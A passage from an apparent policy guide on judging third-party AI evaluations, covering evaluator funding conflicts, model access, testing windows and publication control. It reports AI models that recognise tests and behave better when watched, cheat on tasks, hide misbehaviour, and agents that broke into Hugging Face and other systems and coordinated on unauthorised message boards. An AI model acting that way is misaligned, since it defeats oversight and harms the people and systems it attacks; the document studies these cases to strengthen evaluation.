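The trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, because the researchers introduced the reforms as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that rewarding accuracy had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise the bonus separately. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes how the regulator extended random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Under this system, plants still pay for their audits, but the price is fixed and they can no longer choose the auditor.

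AI developers also choose their evaluators and often pay them, and they too have much to lose from a bad report. But the two cases differ in other ways. More than 40 audit firms were active in the trial's first year, so a plant could easily replace a strict one, whereas a developer that wants a credible test of loss of control has few evaluators to choose from. The Gujarat auditors filed routine numbers that the regulator barely read, while METR publishes long reports for expert readers, some of whom would like to find a mistake. It is also harder to predict which result a developer would prefer than which a polluting plant would, since a high score for hacking ability is alarming but also advertises a powerful model.

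The trial suggests that professional qualifications and the threat of being struck off may not be enough to ensure accurate reports when the client controls the auditor's income. It also shows the value of repeating a sample of the tests without warning. Its 29% figure is not an estimate of how many reassuring findings about AI are false.

### Bond ratings and drug trials

Careful evaluators are more likely to shift their judgement slightly than to fabricate results. Credit ratings provide a good example. Rating agencies once earned their money from the investors who used the ratings. In 1970, Moody's began to charge the companies whose bonds it rated, and S&P followed in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

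When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, and the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. A general improvement in the bonds cannot explain why the difference disappeared, because Moody's was rating the same bonds.

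The comparison is good evidence that the payer matters, but it does not establish which agency was more accurate. Investors also have their own interests, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research suggesting that investor-paid ratings are likely to favour those clients' positions. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors who could scrutinise the rating.

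The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that charging issuers gives the market a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It notes that higher-rated mortgage securities defaulted less often than lower-rated ones even in the 2008–09 financial crisis. This is a fair defence of how the agencies ranked securities, but not of the level of the ratings, because raising every rating by one step would leave the order unchanged. An official reading an AI evaluation usually cares about the level, because the decision depends on whether a model has crossed a threshold. A shift of a fifth of a category would make no difference to most models, but it could decide the result for one near the threshold.

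Drug research offers far more data, but the data are harder to interpret. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 of 100 independent trials favoured a drug, about 64 of 100 sponsored trials would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, although Cochrane rated the evidence for that figure as low quality.

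Sponsored studies did no worse on the standard checks for bias, and did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who receives the drug. Cochrane concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard checks do not explain. A sponsor might, for example, compare its drug with a weak competitor and then carry out every later step correctly. A more innocent possibility is that companies pay for trials mainly when they have good reason to expect success. The review did not assign treatments or sponsors at random, so it cannot fully separate these two explanations.

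Newer figures have the same limitation. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone, against 80% of trials that industry co-funded. These trials were all highly cited, and trials of successful drugs are presumably cited more often.

Sponsors often design drug trials and employ some of the authors. In AI, the closest parallel is a developer's own testing, or the expert panels OpenAI convened for its own assessment, rather than a test METR designed. Two lessons still apply to commissioned work. A checklist of good methods can miss a bias introduced by the choice of tasks or comparison model, so an official should find out who made those choices. Cochrane also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their own results less often than those of other studies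 did. An official should therefore read an evaluation's results before its summary, especially if the developer wrote the summary.

### Studies that found no effect of audit fees

Financial auditing offers the best evidence for trusting evaluators paid by their clients. Researchers often study "going-concern" opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive. Clients dislike these warnings, so an auditor swayed by fees should issue fewer of them. In *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no association between these opinions and either audit or non-audit fees.

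American auditors may behave well because they fear lawsuits and damage to their reputation. Hope and Langli (2007), in *Auditor independence in a private firm and low litigation risk setting*, tested this on private companies in Norway, where both risks are small. They counted only 40 court cases against Norwegian auditors between 1945 and 2005. Their samples ranged from about 17,000 to 433,000 company-years, depending on the test. Auditors who earned high fees were no less likely to issue a warning or other critical opinion. Hope and Langli suggest that professional ethics and the long-term value of a reputation for integrity outweigh the short-term gain from pleasing a client.

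But Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that Australian auditors issued fewer going-concern warnings to distressed clients that bought more non-audit services from them. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* notes that earlier studies may have found no effect because going-concern opinions and similar measures are too blunt to detect a real one. That seems less likely for a sample as large as the Norwegian one, but an auditor could soften a report in many ways without dropping the warning.

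These studies also compare auditors who earn more from a client with auditors who earn less, but the client pays in every case. If being paid by the client made all auditors slightly more lenient, the comparison could miss it. The bond-rating study avoids this problem because it covers the same agency before and after the payer changed.

AI evaluators also depend on far fewer clients than auditors do. Hope and Langli report about 1.6 million audited accounts in Norway between 1994 and 2004, and 514 authorised audit firms in 2003. That is very roughly 280 accounts per firm each year, so a typical firm could afford to lose a client. METR lists five developers with which it has piloted risk assessments. A paid evaluator with five clients of equal size would earn 20% of its income from each, not far from the 30% in the example. Auditors also have professional standards for when to issue a warning,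 which makes it easier to criticise them for not issuing one. An evaluator who decides that a model falls just short of a dangerous threshold has far fewer standards to be judged by.

### Reputation, scale and donors

The Norwegian result gives some support to the argument that reputation keeps evaluators honest. A developer hires an outsider partly so that other people will believe the result, and a report from an evaluator known to be lenient does little to convince them. The earlier calculation shows how strong this restraint has to be. If an evaluator saves 6% of its revenue by softening a finding, but would lose half its revenue if exposed, softening is profitable only if the chance of exposure is below 12%.

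Some mistaken findings are much more likely to be exposed than others. If an evaluator reports that a model cannot carry out a certain cyberattack, and the model then goes on sale, outsiders will soon find out whether that was true. A judgement about a developer's internal monitoring, or a choice between two defensible readings of ambiguous data, may stay unchecked for years. An evaluator's reputation is therefore a better reason to trust findings that others can test than findings that rest on confidential evidence.

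An evaluator's incentives also depend on whose approval brings it work. Duflo and colleagues explain that auditors in Gujarat had an incentive to build a reputation for leniency because the plants they audited hired them. A government can change this incentive for AI evaluators by saying publicly which evaluators' work it relies on and why. Developers have less reason to hire a weak evaluator if they know officials will ignore its work.

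Evaluators that take no fees are the obvious alternative, but there may not be enough of them. *FYI* describes how METR competes for staff with developers that offer very high pay, and how its fundraising limits its hiring. METR's finances have improved since then, and its $71 million in recent commitments suggests that donations can support at least one large evaluator. Donations may not be enough to support ten such evaluators, or to pay for repeat testing, which donors find less exciting. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people on frontier AI evaluation.

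Fees also have advantages. They make wealthy developers pay for tests of their own products, and they give evaluators an income that does not depend on donors' changing priorities. The low prices in Gujarat show that underpaid work can be as unreliable as compromised work. A government that refused all paid evaluations would lose Apollo's findings and discourage others from entering the field. It would do better to use paid evaluations and check them more carefully where the evaluator depends heavily on one client.

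Many people who donate to AI safety organisations do so because they think AI is dangerous, so an evaluator that found nothing worrying for several years might struggle to raise money. This pressure works in the opposite direction to pressure from a developer. A reassuring finding therefore deserves extra weight when worried donors fund the evaluator, as does an alarming finding when the developer pays. When one evaluator of each kind reaches the same result, funding is a poor explanation for it.

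Donors can also be more concentrated than clients. Epoch AI's funders page lists about $50 million in donations with stated amounts, of which Coefficient Giving supplied about $48 million, or roughly 95%. That is three times the share in the example of the developer, although a foundation has no model to sell. Donors may also have financial ties to developers. Jaan Tallinn, who gave Epoch $600,000 in January 2025, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Some foundations have rules about such ties, and Coefficient Giving forbids its staff to trade in companies on a restricted list. Neither example suggests that a donor has influenced a finding, but donors can still have an interest in the result.

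### What to ask the evaluator

Brundage and colleagues recommend requiring evaluators to disclose their financial relationships, and several of these researchers work for evaluators that would have to comply. Until such a rule exists, officials have to ask evaluators about these relationships. The developer should first confirm in writing that its contract allows the evaluator to answer.

1. What share of the evaluator's income came from this developer in each of the past three years? A percentage is enough, and most organisations will give one more readily than the amount of a fee. The official should ask the same about the largest donor.

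2. What did the developer provide free or at a discount? The answer should include model credits used for the evaluator's own research, with an estimate of what they would have cost. An evaluator that could not afford to replace them depends on the developer even if it has never sent an invoice.

3. Who owns shares in whom? This covers holdings by the evaluator and its senior staff, and also investors or major donors with a stake in the developer.

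4. What else has the evaluator sold to the developer, or offered to sell? Advice on the safeguard or policy under review matters most. In that case the official should look for another evaluator's opinion, because disclosure does not make people impartial about their own work.

5. Which members of the team have worked for the developer, and which have since joined it or are discussing a job there? Developers pay far more than most nonprofits can, so a researcher may have a personal reason to stay on good terms even if their employer refuses all fees. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. Evaluators need people who understand how developers work, and a strict ban would exclude many of the best. An official can reasonably accept former employees on the team, but should ask that nobody currently negotiating for a job with the developer has the final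 say on the findings.

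## Who grants the access

An evaluator that refuses all fees still can't test an unreleased closed model until the developer grants it access. The evaluator may therefore soften its criticism so that it is invited back. Even if it doesn't, it can be wrong about things the developer never showed it.

A second evaluator with less to lose is a useful check when pressure may have softened a finding. But if the developer left something out, a second evaluator with the same access will probably miss it too, and their agreement will make the finding look better supported than it is. Missing information can lead an evaluator to overestimate a danger as well as overlook one, so it doesn't always favour the developer.

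### Pressure without a threat

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) draw on Whittaker's earlier argument that relying on industry's infrastructure quietly discourages researchers from reporting anything that could lead to them losing access later. Adan and colleagues also examined twelve African AI evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. In those projects, evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, funding and model access behind them had at most partial independence.

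That result is weaker than it sounds because the study counts evaluators as independent only if they can choose, publish and continue their tests without a provider's approval. A lack of control over access therefore lowers the rating almost by definition. The result also doesn't show that any finding was wrong. Better evidence comes from METR, which has acknowledged in two of its reports that wanting good relations with developers affected how it worked.

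A public evaluator may need the goodwill of a foreign government as well as the developer's. In September 2026, the White House held up the UK AI Security Institute's access to models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the reason given was "because they're American companies".

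### What each kind of access can support

The table sets out five kinds of access. Evaluators often get several at once.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | Conclusion it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send prompts and read the answers | The model can do what it did in the test | Whether better prompting would bring out more |
| Reasoning traces | Read the raw chain of thought as well | Whether a low score reflects inability, refusal or cheating | Whether the model recognised a test without writing that down |
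| Versions without safeguards | Test a model that rarely refuses, or switch off its filters | What a user could get after defeating the safeguards | Whether the safeguards hold in the released product |
| Model internals | Inspect or alter the model's internal states, or retrain it | A firmer upper limit on ability, and signs of behaviour the model hides | How the company uses and monitors the model |
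| Documents and staff | Read internal results, logs and incident reports, and question employees | Whether the company's practice matches its claims | Anything the company held back |

Alarming findings need less access than reassuring ones. An evaluator with only query access can prove that a model is able to break into a test network by getting it to do so. A claim that a model can't or won't do something depends on how thoroughly the evaluator could test it. If a model behaves dangerously once in every 1,000 runs, an evaluator that makes 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of missing the behaviour (0.999 to the power of 1,000), and needs about 3,000 runs to bring that chance down to 5%. Customers who run the model a million times would see it about 1,000 times.

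Deeper access to a model makes the search for dangerous capabilities more efficient. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an evaluator who can see the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words can directly estimate how often it will give a particular response, using fewer runs. Retraining the model on chosen examples can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss, which gives a more reliable upper limit on what it can do. Evaluators who can only query a model have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change its behaviour. These evaluators would struggle to find backdoors even with a full description of the training data, so documents can't make up for limited access to the model.

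SecureBio's work on OpenAI's newest flagship shows the value of giving evaluators a version with some safeguards turned off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether the model would help users evade biosecurity screening, the checks meant to stop people from ordering dangerous genetic material. The model refused with all the production safeguards running, but an early version rarely refused when OpenAI's separate filters were switched off, so almost all the refusals on that task depended on the filters. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters. An evaluator with access only to the finished product would have seen only refusals and would not have found the problem.

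Charnock and colleagues group access into three levels. They consider queries and minimal information suitable for minor updates or low-risk models, and partial access to internals suitable for releases with a significant jump in ability. They suggest the deepest level when, for example, a decision to deploy the model depends on the result. An official who wants to skip a government test before a ministry adopts a model is arguably in that position, but evaluators currently rarely get that level of access.

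Even the deepest access that developers now offer requires some trust in them. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and put the best current practice at the first level. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, which is not yet feasible. A government that relies on a commissioned evaluation today therefore also relies on the developer's honesty with the evaluator.

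### How long evaluators get

The European code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. Actual testing windows are often much shorter, according to the list in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled with an AI model's help and some spot checks. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 took three weeks in the summer of 2025. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Britain's institute had three working days and its American counterpart had a week. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April. The list includes only models for which someone disclosed a window, so it may not be typical of the industry.

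The access period in the latest example was longer. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release. That is 15 weekdays, three-quarters of the European figure. However, OpenAI supplied updated launch candidates on 6 November, so SecureBio had only about a week with safeguards close to those customers would get.

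Charnock and colleagues say that an evaluator with one to three weeks can usually run its existing tests and find obvious problems, but lacks time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. A longer window can delay a release and take up the developer's staff time, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the early results no longer describe it. A short window is therefore less of a concern for a minor update that familiar tests can cover than for a model with abilities nobody has measured before.

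### Models that recognise tests

Apollo Research ran out of time to assess Claude Opus 4.6. It received one version on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, less than two weeks before release. According to Ivanov, a forum commenter who quotes the system card, Apollo gave the model's high awareness of being tested as one reason it could not properly assess the model's alignment. Apollo expected the experiments needed to get around this problem to take a long time, and it declined to give a formal assessment. Declining was the right response to inadequate access, but an official who skimmed the card and saw Apollo's name could easily have thought the model had passed.

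Apollo made the general argument three months later, in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). A model that can tell a test from real use may behave well only during the test. In a joint experiment with OpenAI on its model o3, Apollo removed speculation about being tested from the model's reasoning, and the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When the experimenters inserted such speculation instead, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. They could not have found this through queries alone, because they had to edit the model's reasoning while it worked.

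Evaluators can miss a model's awareness of being tested even if they read its reasoning. Anthropic examined the internal states of its model Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken test awareness 6.5% of the time, about eight times as often as the model mentioned it in writing. Apollo Research therefore asks for access to internal states as well as raw reasoning, retraining and versions with fewer safeguards. Some developers can also suppress a model's sense that it is in a test, and Apollo wants outsiders to be able to do this too. More broadly, it says outside evaluators should get whatever access the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that the outsiders don't need it.

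Apollo sells this kind of evaluation, so it would benefit commercially from deeper access. But the figure for Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic, which has no obvious reason to exaggerate it, and METR reached a similar view while testing GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found the model's open cheating somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If later models misbehave much less, METR may worry more, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. METR says a traditional test before release cannot determine whether such models behave better or are hiding their misbehaviour.

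The evaluator's level of access matters most for claims about a model's intentions, such as "we found no sign of deception". It matters less for a test of what a model knows about viruses, although a model could deliberately underperform there too. An official should be reluctant to rely on a reassuring finding about deception if the evaluator could only send prompts, even if the evaluator was excellent and had a month to test the model.

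Apollo has since argued, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), that deeper access to the finished model would still come too late for some risks. It points out that a model may do harm inside the company long before release, and that the danger depends partly on the company's monitoring and controls.

### The terms of METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, partly closed that gap. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside a company could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and told it a good deal about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided what non-public information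 METR could disclose in a public one.

This was unusually generous access, and METR says that it also had more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations. But the companies took part voluntarily, and METR made concessions:

- A company could leave silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of any of its non-public information in the report.
- METR set itself a "relatively high bar" for contesting the companies' redactions.
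- It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main question.
- It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

The third concession resembles ordinary editing, since most careful writers would drop a claim that is both shaky and beside the point. But METR doesn't say whether it was equally strict with flattering claims, which no company had a reason to complain about. What counts as beside the point also depends on the reader. METR was asking about agents that escape control. A ministry choosing between two suppliers might have found the missing comparisons, and perhaps some of the missing claims, more useful than the main conclusion.

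METR says it stands by its claims and conclusions despite all this, and there is good reason to believe it, partly because METR volunteered the facts that might make people doubt it. But a report can still omit something an official needed to know, even if the evaluator honestly stands by every sentence in it.

### What silent exit hides

Silent exit affects which companies appear in the report. Suppose ten companies join an assessment, five with sound monitoring and five with poor monitoring. Each company sees the draft findings about itself, and three with poor monitoring leave. Five of the seven companies in the published report, or 71%, have sound monitoring, compared with 50% of the original ten. The sample is skewed even though every finding in the report is correct and no evaluator has softened anything.

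Nothing suggests that this happened in METR's pilot, but readers can't tell whether an absent company left, declined to join or was never invited. The doubt matters most for the pilot's reassuring conclusion, that agents in early 2026 could not have made an unauthorised operation very hard to shut down. One company with more capable agents or weaker controls could be an exception, and such a company would have had the most reason to leave. The alarming conclusion, that agents could plausibly have started a small unauthorised operation, is much less vulnerable to this bias.

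The option to leave also gives a company more bargaining power while it stays. If the evaluator insists on including an embarrassing detail, the company can leave without public consequences, and the evaluator loses everything it learned there. That may be one reason METR didn't contest more redactions.

METR could reasonably reply that some companies might not have joined without the option to leave, and that a report on four companies is better than none. That seems right for a first attempt. The evaluator could still let companies leave, and remove much of the doubt by publishing how many started and how many finished, without naming those that left.

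### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. The three worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, on seven agreed questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July.

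Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both were out of scope. The scope also excluded whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective. A government deciding whether to trust OpenAI's next agent would want to know about all of these.

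The investigators could not query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could read what the agents had written, but they couldn't rerun the model with different instructions to see how its behavior changed. They also had no direct access to data on OpenAI's systems and had to request what they wanted.

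OpenAI did respond to those requests. It had planned a two-day visit, but invited the team back twice when they raised questions about the data. On the first two visits, the team worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' activity that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received a much fuller set, bringing the total to about 1,300. They learned only on that visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent, which had given hundreds of assignments to the others. If the team had written their report after two days, they could have been entirely honest and still have misunderstood one of the main participants.

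Because time was short and the transcripts were long, the investigators also had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent using stolen credentials had acted maliciously. METR says people with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

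METR also acknowledges some pressure on its judgement. Its investigators knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and this affected how they drafted and edited it. They too stand by their substantive conclusions. Their motive is easy to sympathise with, because they were partly protecting a practice they consider good for the public. But it would still bias a report in the developer's favour, and a rule against taking the developer's money would not prevent that.

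Fortune (2026) asked why OpenAI had allowed so few days and such a narrow scope. Outsiders can't tell how much of this was due to secrecy and how much to confusion while OpenAI's own investigation was still under way.

### Developers' reasons to open up, and to hold back

Developers also need credible evaluators. An evaluator has some bargaining power because it would embarrass the company that commissioned the report by writing "we saw too little to judge." In the OpenAI investigation, for example, the team noted gaps in its second draft, and OpenAI invited it back with more data. OpenAI also gave the investigators about $400,000 of free model use and made nine researchers available to them.

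But OpenAI did this after a public scandal, when many people were waiting for the result. A developer has less to fear from a routine release, when few readers will ask how long the evaluator had. It may also be able to do without the evaluator, since California and New York don't require one. Developers may also give less access than they publicly promised. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

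Giving evaluators access creates real security risks. According to Charnock and colleagues, an evaluator could use a model's output probabilities to work out details of its design, which competitors would like to know. Leaked records of how testers got around the safeguards would help criminals. An evaluator who works with several developers might also unintentionally carry one company's methods to another.

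Other industries have found ways to manage such risks. Charnock and colleagues list accounts that expire automatically, reading rooms on the company's premises and connections that let outsiders study a model's internals without copying it. Evaluators can also take precautions. METR, for example, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, argues that AI companies can allow outside access, since outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property.

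These precautions take staff time, which a developer with a release due next week may not be able to spare. Still, security is usually a better reason to control how an evaluator examines something than to refuse access altogether. OpenAI had a stronger case than most for locking away the model that attacked Hugging Face. But even a justified refusal leaves the evaluator without the evidence, so an official can accept that OpenAI acted sensibly and still conclude that nobody outside the company knows why the model behaved as it did.

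### Asking what the developer refused

Before relying on a finding, an official should ask the evaluator for a short, dated list of what it requested, what it received and what the developer refused, with the developer's reasons. The developer should have explained any refusal to the evaluator, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends. Some of this information may be confidential, but OpenAI agreed from the start that METR could describe the general scope and terms of its investigation, so it is reasonable to ask for at least that much.

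The list should identify the model version the evaluator tested, the days the evaluator had working access and any later changes. It should also state whether the developer's own testers used data, tools or model versions that the evaluator lacked. If they did, the official can ask the developer why.

A list of refusals will not include requests the evaluator never made because it expected to be refused. The official should therefore also ask what the evaluator would have examined with another month and no restrictions. Evaluators may find this easier to answer than whether anyone pressured them, because they can answer without accusing a client or partner. When an assessment involves several companies, the official should ask how many began it and how many withdrew.

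The official should ask the developer the same questions separately. If the developer's account differs from the evaluator's, the cause may be a misunderstanding, but the official should resolve the difference before using the finding.

Some refusals of access don't affect an evaluator's conclusion. An evaluator that never saw the training data can still show that a model writes working attack code. But if the developer refused to provide a version without safeguards, the evaluator has little basis for saying that the model couldn't help a novice who got past the safeguards. For each refusal, the official should ask the evaluator whether the missing material could have changed its conclusion. If so, the government should get that material itself or run its own test on that point.

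## Who decides what is published

An evaluator with all the access it asked for may still need the developer's permission to report its findings. The terms of that permission determine whether a government hears about a finding, and developers rarely make them public. OpenAI published some of its terms in November 2025, in an appendix to its account of external testing.

### OpenAI's contract excerpts

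OpenAI calls the contract excerpts illustrative. They seem to come from at least two contracts, because the evaluator is the "Supplier" in one excerpt and the "Researcher" or "Receiving Party" in another. The two contracts give evaluators different rights, and OpenAI doesn't say which evaluators signed which contract.

Under the Supplier contract, an evaluator may use its work for research, academic publication or education, provided the use is non-commercial and does not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without written permission. The evaluator must also submit it to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure". Because this covers disclosure as well as publication, the evaluator would need approval even to brief a ministry privately. The excerpt sets no limit on OpenAI's reasons for refusing and no deadline for its answer. A slow answer could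 do as much damage as a refusal, since a report on a new model is most useful in the days around the model's release.

Confidential information includes the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released to the general public by the date the evaluator proposes to publish, and anything the evaluator created or discovered by using such a model. The definition also covers "versions and snapshots" of models. OpenAI doesn't release the versions without safeguards that it lends to evaluators, so results from them stay confidential even after the model goes on sale. One such version was an early GPT-6.2 Astra, which SecureBio found rarely refused without its filters. SecureBio could publish this finding, presumably because OpenAI agreed.

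A model that OpenAI keeps for internal use never becomes public either. If an evaluator found a model too dangerous to sell, and OpenAI responded by canceling the launch but let its own staff keep using the model, the finding would stay confidential because the launch was canceled.

Another clause makes the evaluator's work product confidential. The contract's terms are also confidential, so an evaluator couldn't show an official the clause that prevents it from answering.

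The Researcher contract is looser. An evaluator may include results from the generally available version of a model in non-commercial research without asking, but results from other versions still need written approval. The evaluator must keep information confidential for two years after OpenAI shares it, and must protect trade secrets for as long as they remain trade secrets. Two years is far too long to wait when making a decision about a current model, though it may suit academic research. Information that OpenAI shared about GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 would stay confidential until mid-2028, but OpenAI released a newer flagship model within five months of METR's report.

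METR says it can freely publish the parts of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation that depended only on information that is now public. This arrangement is closer to the Researcher contract than to the Supplier contract.

### What an evaluator could tell a government

If a ministry asks an evaluator what it found, the evaluator can repeat anything already public and pass on anything OpenAI has approved. Under the Researcher contract, it can also point to research on the version that customers use. Neither contract allows it to disclose a recent, unpublished result from a pre-release version without OpenAI's approval, however alarming the result is.

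The Researcher contract makes an exception for disclosures "required by law or court order". The evaluator must still make diligent efforts to limit what it discloses, seek confidential treatment for it and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. The exception doesn't cover informal requests from officials, so it helps only a government with the power to demand an answer. The Supplier excerpts include no such exception, although a private contract generally can't excuse anyone from obeying a court order. An official with a statutory power to demand documents should therefore consider using it even when the evaluator is willing to help, because a formal demand gives the evaluator some protection against a claim that it broke its contract.

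The European Commission can also avoid the evaluator's contract by evaluating a model itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces a regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, on how the Commission evaluates general-purpose models. The regulation covers the technical means by which developers must grant access and the appointment of independent experts. A new evaluation would take longer than getting a copy of an existing report, but no developer would have to approve the text.

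Evaluators also restrict what they themselves disclose. METR tells its staff to base any comments about developers on public information, and trains them with mock questioning. Its policy lists confirming that METR *doesn't* have access to something as an easy mistake. This caution is sound, because if METR said "no" whenever it had not received a model, people would take a refusal to answer as a "yes". But it also means that an official who asks METR whether it tested a particular unreleased model will not find out.

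### OpenAI's reason, and what has changed

OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Its examples of reports published after such a review include METR's and Irregular's on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's on the earlier model o1. There is a good case for some kind of check, because a report on biological tests might include details that would help a poisoner, and a report on safeguards might describe a working way around them. METR considers it very reasonable for developers to make sure evaluators do not accidentally reveal sensitive intellectual property.

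The contract gives OpenAI much broader power than that reason requires. Nothing in the excerpts limits OpenAI to considering secrets and errors when it decides whether to approve a text. That limit comes from the company's stated policy and, in METR's case, an informal understanding. Such an understanding will probably hold when a report is mildly embarrassing, but is less certain to hold when a report could delay a major release.

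The arrangement for ordinary model evaluations seems to have changed little. METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max carries the same notice about OpenAI's approval as its report on GPT-5.6 Sol seven months later. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was somewhat more open, because METR could describe the general terms of the work, which the Supplier contract would have kept confidential. But METR says OpenAI could redact any other non-public information.

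OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) asks evaluators to report many details that an official would want, such as the version they tested, the effort they put in and their checks for cheating. All of this is "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", and the playbook does not settle who decides what counts as a concern. The Frontier Model Forum says the industry still has to develop protocols for sharing findings while protecting commercial information.

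After four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cyber tests, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. Anthropic says METR gets wide-ranging access for an initial eight weeks, and that its employees may share confidential information with METR. Anthropic's description of the agreement does not cover who approves METR's report, and the permission for employees to share information does not allow METR to pass it on to a government.

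### Five powers over a report

A developer with publication control may hold up to five different powers, and they do not all harm the reader.

Correcting factual errors usually improves a report. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies structured opportunities to correct them, without undue influence on the conclusions. METR did roughly this with its *Frontier Risk Report*. It sent companies a draft a week before the planned publication date, for their information rather than their approval, and made minor edits in response.

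Redacting secrets removes true information, ideally for reasons unrelated to whether it flatters the developer. METR's private report to OpenAI on the Hugging Face incident quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets. Readers can't check the paraphrases against the originals, but they can tell which passages are in METR's words.

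**Editing conclusions** is more dangerous because it may leave no visible gap. In banking, consultants have altered reports to a regulator at a client's request. With AI evaluations, the harder cases are edits that fall between correcting a fact and softening a judgement. After OpenAI commented on the Hugging Face report, METR made "corrections and edits to structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". Comments from people who know the systems may well have made the report fairer. But an official who has time to read only two pages of a 91-page report depends heavily on what the evaluator chose to emphasise. METR had reported no change of tone after OpenAI's review in June, so its later admission is informative.

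**Withholding a report** leaves the official with nothing to read, and often with no sign that a report exists.

A developer can choose which report to quote even if it has no contractual power over the text. If it commissions three evaluations, it can describe the most reassuring one at length in its system card and barely mention the others, without writing anything inaccurate. Brundage and colleagues warn about a related practice, in which a company shops for a favourable auditor before the work begins.

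Developers allow some adverse findings to be published. METR published its criticism of Anthropic's risk report and its account of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, and SecureBio published the weakness it found in Astra. These cases can't show how often developers suppress findings, because a withheld report leaves no public trace. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders can also rarely detect softened findings from public information.

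An evaluator can make some editing visible by publishing more than one version. After METR criticised part of Anthropic's risk report, Anthropic planned changes to the report. METR then published an updated review alongside the original, with an appendix on the differences. Readers can see where METR's view changed and judge whether the new evidence justified the change.

### When a developer summarises an evaluator

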